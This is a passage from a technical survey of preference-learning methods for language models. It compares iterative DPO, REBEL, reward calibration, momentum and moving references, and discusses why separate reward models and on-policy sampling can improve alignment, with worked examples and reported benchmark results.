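Take one pair, and let d be the score gap and g the implicit-reward gap that the policy learns. If the first response wins with probability p, the expected DPO loss is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

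The slope of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. If the developer draws winners with Bradley-Terry probabilities, then p = σ(d), so the minimum is at g = d and the policy learns the gap at its true size.

If the higher-scoring response always wins, as under the best-against-worst rule, p is 1 and the slope is negative for every finite g. These are the one-sided labels, also called hard labels, that leave the loss without a finite minimum. For B and A, the two kinds of label give these losses:

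| Implicit-reward gap of B over A | Loss if B wins 73% of the time | Loss if B always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 0.00005 |

With hard labels, the gap at the end of training depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and β, but not on the size of the score gap. K and β alone therefore don't determine the policy, and the formula with exp(K r/β) gives at most the direction in which the policy changes.

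Soft labels let the developer avoid hard labels without drawing winners at random. They put p itself into the loss above, so both responses count as winners, each with its own weight. Random draws have the same optimum on average, but they add noise that a large network can fit when there is only one draw per pair, and soft labels remove this noise.

Soft labels require scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, which a published reward model may not use. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, trained with soft labels from the reward model ArmoRM and multiplied its score gaps by 100 before converting them to probabilities. On that scale, a raw gap of 0.01 means a 73 per cent preference. A different multiplier would have set a different target, so the developer still has to choose how strongly the scores should count, even with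 soft labels.

The reference also affects how hard labels act. The update on a pair is proportional to σ(−g), which is 0.5 when the policy matches the reference and about 0.05 once the gap g in favour of the winner reaches 3. If every round keeps the original reference, pairs that the policy already separates well get only small updates, so training tends to slow down, although it has no finite end point. If each round instead takes the current policy as its reference, every gap starts again at zero and the factor returns to 0.5.

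### REBEL: fitting the score gaps directly

Another way to keep the scale is to do without labels. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train the policy to predict the difference between two scores. In each round, REBEL minimises the average of

[β log(π(y₁)/π_k(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_k(y₂)) − (r(y₁) − r(y₂))]².

The first two terms are the implicit-reward gap relative to the latest policy, and the last is the score gap. For A and C, the loss is lowest when the implicit-reward gap is exactly 2. A gap of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of 1, whereas under hard-label DPO the loss would be lower at 3 than at 2. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the new policy is proportional to π_k exp(r/β), which is the recursion for a moving reference.

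The size of the reward gap between two responses seems to be useful information. On summaries of Reddit posts, Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with a version of iterative DPO that used only which response scored higher. Both methods used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and updated the reference model during training. Averaged over three runs, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for iterative DPO. The KL divergences from the starting model were similar, at 29.0 for REBEL and 28.1 for iterative DPO, so moving farther from that model does not alone explain REBEL's higher win rate.

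Gao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for moving the reference to the latest policy. If every update stays close to the original policy instead, they argue, the policy can keep moving around within a fixed distance of the original, and it is hard to prove that it improves. With a moving reference, they can bound the gap in average reward between the best policy trained so far and any policy that the training data covers. The bound shrinks as rounds accumulate, except for a term that accounts for fitting errors. The policy moves around the original in this way only when updates are inexact, because exact updates with a fixed reward estimate and a fixed reference reach their target in the first round and stay there.

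Kim and colleagues object to what REBEL converges to when each round is solved exactly. The scores add up from round to round, so the policy ends on a single best response, and the preference probabilities it implies become certainties. This maximises the average reward, so Gao and colleagues' guarantee holds. Kim and colleagues agree with the algebra, but they want the policy to match π\*, including the probability that π\* gives to second-best responses.

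### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues propose two ways to stop the accumulation. The simpler one replaces π_k with π_0 in the loss, so that every round has the same target, as in DPO with a fixed reference.

The other repair, which they call reward calibration, keeps the latest policy as the reference but subtracts what the policy has already learned from the score:

r_k(y) = r(y) − c log(π_k(y)/π_0(y)).

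With c = β, the subtracted term is the implicit reward relative to π_0. In the running example, the implicit rewards after the first round are −0.16, 0.84 and 1.84. Subtracting them from the scores of 0, 1 and 2 gives 0.16 for all three responses, so there are no gaps left to learn and the policy doesn't change. For REBEL's squared loss, this version is algebraically the same as the simpler repair, because the terms in π_k cancel.

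A smaller c removes only part of the implicit reward. If c is less than 2β, exact rounds converge to π_0 exp(r/c), scaled to sum to 1, so the final policy depends on c as the penalty, and β affects only the speed of convergence. With β = 1 and c = 0.5, the probabilities in the example approach 0.534, 0.434 and 0.032, the same as after two uncorrected rounds.

Gao and colleagues had used the same correction in 2024. In their summarisation runs, they subtracted 0.05 × log(π_k/π_0) from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. By the formula above, those runs were converging towards the ordinary RLHF optimum with a penalty of 0.05 rather than towards a single response. They set the coefficient to zero for their Llama 3 runs, and Kim and colleagues' criticism applies to REBEL without the correction.

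### The five-round test

To test their prediction, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for five rounds with each method, using ArmoRM as the frozen reward model. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | REBEL's penalty β | REBEL (%) | With reward calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 10⁻² | 43.8 | 42.7 |
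| 4 | 10⁻² | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 10⁻² | 42.9 | 44.1 |

REBEL peaked in the third round and then declined, while the calibrated version improved in every round. Kim and colleagues take this as confirming their analysis. The differences are small, though, and they report a single result for each round, with no repeats or error bars. In a separate summarisation experiment, they averaged five runs.

The first row gives a rough check on the noise. Before the first round, π_k equals π_0, so the calibration term is zero and the two methods should be the same. Yet their results differ by 1.8 points, more than both REBEL's later decline of 0.9 and the calibrated version's final lead of 1.2. Either chance alone can produce differences this large, or the two runs differed in some other setting. In both cases, the table is weak evidence that calibration helps.

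Results also levelled off in Gao and colleagues' own three rounds on the same model. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 48.3 to 50.0 and then 49.7 per cent, and on Arena-Hard it fell from 34.5 to 30.4 and then 30.0 per cent. They suspected overfitting to the training prompts, which they reused in every round. Overfitting and accumulated scores would explain a late decline equally well.

Kim and colleagues also tested the simpler fix, using soft labels and a β of 0.05. The win rate rose from 37.9 to 41.4 and then 44.0 per cent over three rounds. Since the target was fixed, these gains must come from the policy getting closer to it.

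### Why the policy did not collapse at once

The table shows the penalty schedule that Gao and colleagues recommend, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. A score gap of 0.01 corresponds to a 73 per cent preference on the scale that Kim and colleagues chose for soft labels. With β = 10⁻⁶, one exact round would multiply the odds of the better response by exp(10,000), a number with 4,343 digits, so the policy should collapse almost completely in the first round. The second round would add only one per cent to the exponent, and the third only 0.01 per cent.

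The results show no sign that the policy converged to the highest-scoring of all possible texts. After the first round, the model did better on AlpacaEval 2 and about as well as before on academic tests, and the second round still brought a clear gain. These benchmarks do not measure variety directly, but a policy that had converged in this way would probably produce strange responses.

The likely explanation is that the rounds were far from exact. Because β is so small, the implicit-reward gap in REBEL's loss is negligible until the log-ratios differ by thousands. Until then, each step pushes the pair apart in the same direction, with a gradient proportional to the score gap. A tiny β also makes the gradient tiny, but AdamW rescales gradients by their typical size, which cancels most of that effect. Training lasts only one pass through the prompts, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The learning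 rate and the length of training therefore limit how far the policy moves, and the penalty has little effect.

Gao and colleagues' summarisation results also depart from the formula at ordinary penalties. When they lowered β from 1.4 to 1, the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 14.2 to 29.0, as expected. But lowering it again to 0.5 reduced the divergence to 16.9. A smaller penalty should have let the model move farther in each round, so the optimiser must have had a large influence here too.

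The formula is therefore a poor guide to how far a real round moves the policy, but it does identify a structural difference. Nothing in the objective of a moving-reference method pulls the policy back to where it began, so only the end of training stops it. This is almost as true of the calibrated runs as of REBEL. They used c = 3 × 10⁻⁴, and at the exact optimum for that value a score gap of 0.01 would still multiply the odds by more than 10¹⁴, so any benefit from calibration did not come from a moderate target.

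### The case for moving the reference

Accumulation is an advantage if the aim is a higher average reward. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, He, Yuan and Gu (2024) treat iterative DPO with a moving reference as a proximal-point method, a standard optimisation technique that penalises each step for its distance from the last position. They define the optimal policy as the one that always gives the highest-scoring response, and prove that iterative DPO approaches it, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks in proportion to 1/K when data are plentiful. Kim and colleagues call this outcome degeneracy, but in this analysis it is successful convergence.

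He and colleagues then speed up the process with momentum. After each round, they push the policy some way further in the direction it has just moved, and use the result as the next reference:

π_{k+1} ∝ π̂_{k+1} × (π̂_{k+1}/π̂_k)^m.

Here π̂ is the policy that DPO returns and m sets the size of the extra push. If the scores stay the same, the second round adds (1 + m) times r/β to the exponent instead of r/β, the third adds (1 + m + m²) times r/β, and so on. With m = 0.3, three rounds add as much to the exponent as 3.69 ordinary ones. In the running example, C would reach 0.248 after three rounds instead of 0.123.

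In practice, they extrapolate the model's weights, which takes no training or data. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.1 per cent at the start:

| Round | Iterative DPO: win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | With momentum: win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 | 2,369 | 25.4 | 2,369 |
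| 2 | 26.9 | 2,529 | 29.6 | 2,636 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 2,736 | 31.7 | 2,950 |

Momentum brought most of the third round's gain forward to the second, but it also made the responses lengthen faster. He and colleagues attribute the lengthening to their reward model, which tends to score longer responses higher, and note that the effect builds up over the rounds. Momentum speeds up the accumulation of any trait the reward model scores highly, whether or not people want it.

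After the first round, values of m from 0.1 to 0.6 gave win rates between 24.4 and 28.2 per cent in no clear order, with 0.3 giving the highest. Since the researchers compared the values on the same benchmark, part of the advantage of 0.3 may be luck.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference during offline training without generating new responses. It either blends the current weights into the reference at every step or replaces the reference at fixed intervals. The aim is to stop DPO from shifting probability away from both winner and loser to responses outside the data. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in this pattern because the loss flattens as the gaps widen. Resetting the gaps to zero makes the loss steep again.

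For a model trained from the Llama 3 8B base model, replacing the reference every 32 steps gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2 for plain DPO. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 42.8 and 40.3. The plain DPO results came from an earlier paper with the same set-up. In direct comparisons on Reddit summaries, replacing the reference every 512 steps won 47.4 per cent of cases and lost 42.0 with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. With 12 billion parameters, it won 42.0 and lost 45.6. Replacing the reference therefore helps in some settings, but not reliably.

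Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that plain DPO did not match TR-DPO on a dialogue task at any of the smaller β values they tried, although it should if K rounds at β equal one round at β/K. At large KL divergences from the original model, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's responses higher for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The equivalence holds between exact optima, and hard labels have no finite optimum. Two training runs can therefore end equally far from the original policy but differ in quality because they took different routes.

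A moving reference also helps with responses that were very rare at the start. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes this argument for models that process both images and text, trained in stages of increasing difficulty. If the original reference gives a winning response almost no probability, the log-ratio becomes very large as soon as the policy learns to produce it, and the loss stops giving a useful signal. In the running example, raising C from 0.001 to 0.5 requires a log-ratio of 6.2. With a moving reference, the policy can make that change in smaller steps over several rounds.

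A moving reference also carries errors forward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that noise which distorts one round's policy also distorts the next round's objective once that policy becomes the reference, so mistakes can grow from round to round. In the bound from He and colleagues, the term for errors from limited data also grows with the number of rounds, and momentum makes it larger. With a fixed reference, a later round can correct an earlier round's fitting error because its target does not depend on the earlier policy. The number of rounds also affects the strength of the penalty when the reference moves, so the developer has to choose it as carefully as β.

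## Whether a separate reward estimate adds anything to the preference data

Some rounds of iterative training may help because their reward estimate uses labels that offline DPO did not, as Dong and colleagues' estimate did. Puzzlingly, training on a reward estimate's scores often gives a better policy than DPO even when the estimate is fitted to exactly the same labels.

Scores from a reward estimate trained on the preference data add no information about what people want, and neither do new responses that nobody judges. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data contain about something else. The estimate inherits knowledge from the language model it starts from, but so does a DPO policy that starts from the same model.

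Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, measured the effect on summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model and their DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and used the same 92,900 labelled pairs. For the extra round, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair with the same loss and settings as offline DPO. GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written summaries. The win rates are averages over three runs:

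| Training | 1.4 billion parameters (%) | 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the labels, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on the labels, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| One round from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| One round from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

A round from the starting model scores about six points higher than one pass of DPO. Both take the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the difference.

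The inequality still holds, but it limits what an ideal learner could extract from the labels, and real training extracts less. A number determines its prime factors, but finding them takes computation. Similarly, a separate reward estimate may make part of learning from the labels easier.

### When both routes reach the same policy

There is a good argument that it should make no difference. It has four premises:

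1. The classes match. Every reward function that the reward model can represent is the implicit reward of some policy that the language model can represent, and vice versa, ignoring constants for each prompt.
2. Both classes contain the truth, meaning the true reward and its optimal policy.
3. The labels cover the relevant responses.
4. Training finds the exact optimum at each stage.

DPO minimises the same loss as reward-model fitting, only over the implicit rewards of policies. If the two classes are the same set of functions, the two searches end at the same function:

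r̂(y) = β log(π_DPO(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant.

The second stage of RLHF then looks for the best policy under r̂. By the closed-form solution, that policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) × π_DPO(y) / π_ref(y) = π_DPO(y).

The longer route has gone from labels to a reward and back to the policy that DPO found directly.

RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if their reward and policy classes match and training is exact. That policy is the right one if the classes also contain the truth. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods do equally well when the classes match, even if neither class contains the truth. When the compared responses give poor coverage, many rewards fit the labels equally well, so two training runs can settle on different ones. The next section discusses which responses people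 compare.

### When the models cannot represent the optimum

In practice the classes rarely match. InstructGPT, which Shi and colleagues use as an example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. They work out what happens when one class or both are too limited, assuming unlimited labels and exact training, and judge each policy by the objective J with the true reward:

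| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Both routes find it | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win, and they tie if the classes match |

The lower left cell is the important one for the puzzle. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how DPO goes wrong there. Three responses, F, G and H, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising the probability of F always lowers the probability of G. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely.

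Suppose nearly all the labels compare F with H. People prefer F, so DPO raises θ until the implicit-reward gap between F and H is 1, and in doing so it pushes down G, the best response. A reward model with a free score for each response learns all three rewards correctly from the same labels, because even the rare comparisons are plentiful when labels are unlimited. The second stage can then choose θ with G in view. Gopalan and colleagues analyse the case of a large β, but the effect is just as clear at β = 1:

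| Method | θ | F | G | H | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all labels on F and H | 1.00 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, labels spread evenly over the pairs | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Two-stage RLHF | −1.00 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

When almost all the labels are on one pair, DPO makes the policy worse. When they are spread evenly, it moves θ in the right direction but not far enough. DPO fits the policy's implicit rewards to the labelled gaps, and when no policy can fit them all, the best-fitting policy may not have the highest J.

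Sampling new responses does not necessarily fix this. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does worse than RLHF even though it gets true preference labels on the current policy's responses, and even with a sampling rule designed to make its updates resemble those of RLHF. A perfect fixed reward estimate would supply the same preference probabilities, so rounds of DPO on its scores would have the same limit. A policy class that is too small can explain why PPO on a good reward model beats DPO, but it is a poor explanation of the gains Swamy and colleagues measured, because they used the DPO loss in every run.

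When the classes match but neither contains the truth, online DPO can beat both other methods because it uses new labels, which a fixed reward estimate cannot provide.

Shi and colleagues also tested the table's predictions with GPT-2 Large, treating an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained the whole policy but weakened the learned reward model. Both results match the theory, though the experiments used one 774-million-parameter model and one safety dataset.

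### Rewards may be simpler to learn than policies

Swamy and colleagues try to explain this by how many labels each route needs. Checking that two numbers greater than 1 multiply to 391 takes one multiplication. But a policy that writes the two numbers in order has to favour 17 or 23 as the first, so it must in effect have already factored 391.

The same asymmetry appears in the formula for the optimal policy once it is broken down into tokens. The probability of the next token is proportional to π_ref(token) exp(q/β), where

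q = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

and the average runs over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. A reward model only has to learn r, which it applies to a finished text. DPO has to learn q, which mixes the reward with the reference policy's habits.

Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose that the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward, and the second merely computes a good policy for it. RLHF then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

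Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-token responses where the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features. After n labels, an estimator that exploits this sparsity has an error of order k log(d)/n, while any estimator for the DPO policy has an error of at least order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, leaving out constants. Both classes contain the truth here, so the difference comes only from the limited number of labels. But the smaller error is for an estimator designed to exploit sparsity, which ordinary reward-model training is not explicitly designed to do.

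To check that summaries are easier to judge than to write, Swamy and colleagues had reward models of several sizes pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size. A larger reward model brought no visible improvement, but a larger policy did help.

They also predicted that the advantage of a round would disappear on tasks where writing is no harder than judging. One such task was to summarise a post in two words, and a round raised the DPO policy from 21.9 to only 23.2 per cent. The other task used ROUGE-L as the true reward, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary that the model never sees. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it out. On this task, a round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of plain DPO reached 0.358.

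The predictions came true, but the ROUGE-L result could have other explanations. The original pairs in that task were already the best and worst of 25 summaries from the starting model, so the round changed the data much less than in the main experiment. Shi and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that online DPO cannot help much when the policy class is too limited.

One of Swamy and colleagues' own checks fits their explanation less well. They had the starting model write the original pairs and GPT-4o label them. One pass of DPO then reached 56.8 per cent and one round from the same starting model reached 58.8, so the lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. The reward model was still learning from the same labels as DPO, and summaries were still easier to judge than to write. If that difference in difficulty were the main cause of the lead, most of the lead should have survived. The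 drop suggests that much of the original lead came from training on the model's own responses. A further round from the DPO policy reached 65.2 per cent, but there was no second pass of plain DPO to compare it with.

Simply having more synthetic pairs does not seem to matter. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in a round raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent, and the larger model's from 60.8 to 61.2.

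### How implicit and explicit rewards generalise

If a separate reward model learns better from the same labels, it should also rank unseen responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two were about equal on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the separate model ahead in 52 per cent of the experiments. On other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90 per cent, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

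The difference carried over to training. After ordinary DPO, a Gemma 2B policy had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1 per cent on AlpacaEval. Two rounds of training on responses ranked by the separate model raised it to 13.9 per cent, while two rounds using the implicit reward raised it to 11.1 per cent. In the DICE experiments, however, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than a separate model did.

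In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation that the implicit reward performs poorly because writing a good response is harder than judging one. They trained both kinds of reward on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard. The implicit reward told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.0 for the separate model, even though its policy could not produce any valid routes.

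They also prove that this is possible in general. A policy can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 1, the factor is 7.4, so a policy that is initially correct once in a billion attempts could rank perfectly and still be correct only about seven times in a billion. This weakens the claim that DPO must learn to generate good responses before it can rank them well, but it does not show that the two kinds of reward need the same number of labels.

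Razin and colleagues instead blame the dependence of DPO's implicit reward on particular words. A separate reward model scores a text from the network's internal representation, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. DPO changes token probabilities, and raising one token's probability lowers those of its competitors, including synonyms. In a test that involved agreeing or disagreeing with statements, they trained both kinds of reward to prefer a few handwritten expressions of agreement. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate model was always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

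In more realistic tests with six models, the separate reward also did better than the implicit reward on paraphrased and translated responses. But when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward did as well or better. New rounds often produce familiar content in new words, the kind of change that hurts the implicit reward most.

A third possibility is that DPO memorises noise more easily than a separate reward model does. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, chose the winners at random in a set of training pairs, so there was no real preference to learn. Over three passes, DPO's training loss fell almost to zero while its loss on properly labelled pairs rose. A reward model with the same 1.4-billion-parameter backbone stayed at chance level. They attribute the difference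 to DPO's larger output layer and the separate contribution of each token. Real preference labels also contain a lot of noise that DPO could memorise.

### Separating the reward from the new responses

Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to separating the sources of the gain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to serve as the true reward, used it to label dialogue pairs from about 4,700 prompts, and trained Pythia 2.8B policies on those pairs. The separate reward model had the same backbone and was trained on the same labels. In the iterative runs, each of three rounds used a third of the prompts, with eight responses per prompt.

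Their own method, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but replaces some of the weight on each hard label with the preference probability that the separate model predicts. The win rates below average comparisons with the starting model and with the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Source of the ranking | Original pairs (%) | New responses, three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3 | 66.8 |
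| Separate model, hard labels | – | 72.7 |
| Separate model, soft labels | 68.0 | 74.3 |

In the first row, the original pairs keep their own labels and the policy's implicit reward ranks the new responses, which add 3.5 points. The separate model adds 4.7 points without any new responses, and the two together add 11.0, so each seems to make the other more useful. Soft labels, which added 1.6 points in the rounds, account for some of this.

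The separate model helps only if it is good. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45 per cent of the labels, three rounds with hard labels ended at 11.3 per cent, compared with 37.6 per cent for offline DPO. DP3O, which also used the noisy model's probabilities but kept the original pairs, reached 39.9 per cent.

### Whether a direct method can catch up

DP3O takes 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for the iterative runs. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable, but by their figures it closes only half the gap between offline DPO and rounds with hard labels. It still needs a separate reward model.

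Gopalan and colleagues aim to reach the two-stage solution without a separate reward estimate. Their method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, which would otherwise distort the fit. A penalty applies if they also absorb anything that would change which policy is best. They prove that, for a sufficiently large β, the ideal version of AuxDPO comes as close as desired to the RLHF policy.

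In the example with F, G and H, exact AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5/β, regardless of which pair has the most labels. At β = 10 this is −0.050, close to the two-stage answer of −0.053. At β = 1 it is −0.50, half the two-stage answer of −1.00. The correction is reliable when the policy stays near the reference, but most language-model training uses a small β, which lets the policy move farther.

After training with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, a Llama 3.1 8B model answered 39.3 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1 per cent after DPO and 25.4 per cent before training. But Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so we don't yet know whether it matches two-stage RLHF on a language model.

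The competing explanations predict different results, so they can be tested. If the policy class is too limited, the two-stage advantage should persist however many labels there are, and PPO should beat repeated rounds of DPO that use the same reward estimate. If labels are too scarce, whether because rewards are simpler or because DPO memorises noise, the advantage should shrink as labels accumulate. Shi and colleagues found some evidence for this: with between 1,000 and 9,000 labels, the separate reward model's lead in accuracy was larger when there were fewer labels. If DPO relies too much on particular words, adding paraphrases of the labelled responses should help it more than it helps a separate model. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' comparison with far more labels, and with paraphrases added in half of the runs, would test several of these predictions.

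## How sampling from the current policy improves the training data

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, new responses raised the win rate even when no separate reward model ranked them. The usual explanation is that they give better coverage of the responses the target policy would produce. A partly trained policy's responses are closer to those than the original policy's were, so training on rankings of them does more to move the policy toward its target.

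### Two ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure is a density ratio. If μ is the distribution that the responses come from and π\* is the target policy, then

κ = max over y of π\*(y) / μ(y).

A κ of 1 means the two policies are the same. A high κ means poor coverage, because the target gives some response much more often than it appears in the data. In the running example with β = 1, sampling from the reference policy gives κ = 6.3, which is the ratio for response C. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the target's probability of C from 0.006 to 0.586, which raises κ to 586.

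A model that learns about one response usually learns something about similar ones too, which the density ratio ignores. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses a weaker requirement that allows for this. For any reward function the model might learn, the average squared error on the target's responses must be at most κ times the average squared error on the sampled responses, ignoring constants for each prompt. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length and politeness, the data only need to vary along the features, or combinations of features, on which the target's responses vary.

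Suppose the reward in the example depends on one feature, with a value of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. At β = 0.2, the variance of this feature is 0.093 under the reference policy and 0.294 under the target, so the feature-based κ is 3.2, compared with a density ratio of 586. Comparing A with B is enough to learn the feature's weight, which also determines C's score. This works only if the feature is the right one. If people like C for a quality that A and B lack, comparing A with B provides no information about that quality.

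### Why offline DPO needs broad coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline DPO needs data that cover every possible policy, even one that always gives the rarest response. The density ratio for that policy is 1,000 in the running example. For GPT-2's 24-token continuations, the ratio is at least the number of possible continuations, which has 113 digits, because the rarest continuation cannot be more probable than the average.

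The proof uses three responses, but the reference policy produces only the first two. Lowering the probabilities of those two by the same proportion leaves the DPO loss unchanged and moves probability to the third response, which has no preference labels.

Song and colleagues show that this can happen even if the implicit reward of each of the first two responses is close to its true reward. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.1, the policy gives the third response a probability of 9.5 per cent when β = 1 and 63 per cent when β = 0.1. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the KL penalty would be finite but could still be very large.

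RLHF samples from the policy as it trains, so once the policy starts to give the third response, the penalty for that response lowers its objective. The KL divergence between the best policy for the RLHF objective and the reference policy is also bounded. If all scores lie between −M and M, the best policy can raise the average score by at most 2M. It must also do at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, which has zero penalty, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most 2M/β.

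As a result, the data only have to cover policies within that distance. For both methods, Song and colleagues bound the shortfall in J by a multiple of κ√e, where e is the mean squared error of the reward on the reference policy's responses. κ has to hold for all policies in DPO, but only for those within that distance in RLHF.

RLHF would also fail if a reward model gave the third response an unlimited score, which is why the proof requires bounded scores. Staying close to the reference policy doesn't guarantee good coverage either. For example, a policy that gives 10 per cent of its probability to a response with a reference probability of two in a billion has a KL divergence of only 1.7, but its density ratio for that response is 50 million.

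Song and colleagues also tested whether new responses help when nothing ranks them. Their method, HyPO, trains with the DPO loss on the old labelled pairs and uses fresh responses only to measure and penalise the KL divergence. On Reddit summaries, with averages over three runs, it improved both quality and distance from the reference:

| Policy | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
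| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

Rounds of DPO usually have no such penalty on fresh samples, but ranking new responses can have a similar effect. If a policy has wrongly moved 9.5 per cent of its probability to the third response, a set of 16 samples will include that response about 80 per cent of the time. If its estimated reward is low, it becomes the losing response in the next round's pair.

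### How one round prepares the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, whereas Kim and colleagues study how it changes as the policy trains. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The policy is a linear softmax, π_θ(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(θ·φ(y)). The features φ(y) are fixed vectors of length at most 1, and training changes only the weights θ.
- The target policy belongs to this class, and its weights θ\* lie within a distance R of the starting weights.
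- Every label follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward.
- The target's responses vary in every direction of the feature space, and coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from θ\*.

In each round, the current policy writes n pairs of responses, and each pair receives one label. DPO then fits a new policy to that batch alone, with the original policy as the reference. The labels determine the reward gaps between responses that the current policy tends to give, with a squared error of about 1/n. Multiplying by κ gives the squared error on the target's responses, so after the round the weights are about √(κ/n) from θ\*. The new policy is closer to the target, so the next batch has a lower κ and leaves a smaller error.

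A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can work. Suppose that κ is 10,000 at a distance of 5 from the target and falls exponentially to 1 at the target itself. With constants ignored and 10,000 new pairs in each round, the distances are:

| Round | Distance before | κ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 6.3 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.01 |

If all 30,000 pairs came from the starting policy, κ would stay at 10,000 and the final distance would be 0.58.

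The theorem promises somewhat less than this example. It guarantees that the error shrinks geometrically, by at least a fixed factor each round, until it reaches the noise level of a single batch. To get within a distance ε of θ\*, the two approaches need approximately these numbers of labelled pairs:

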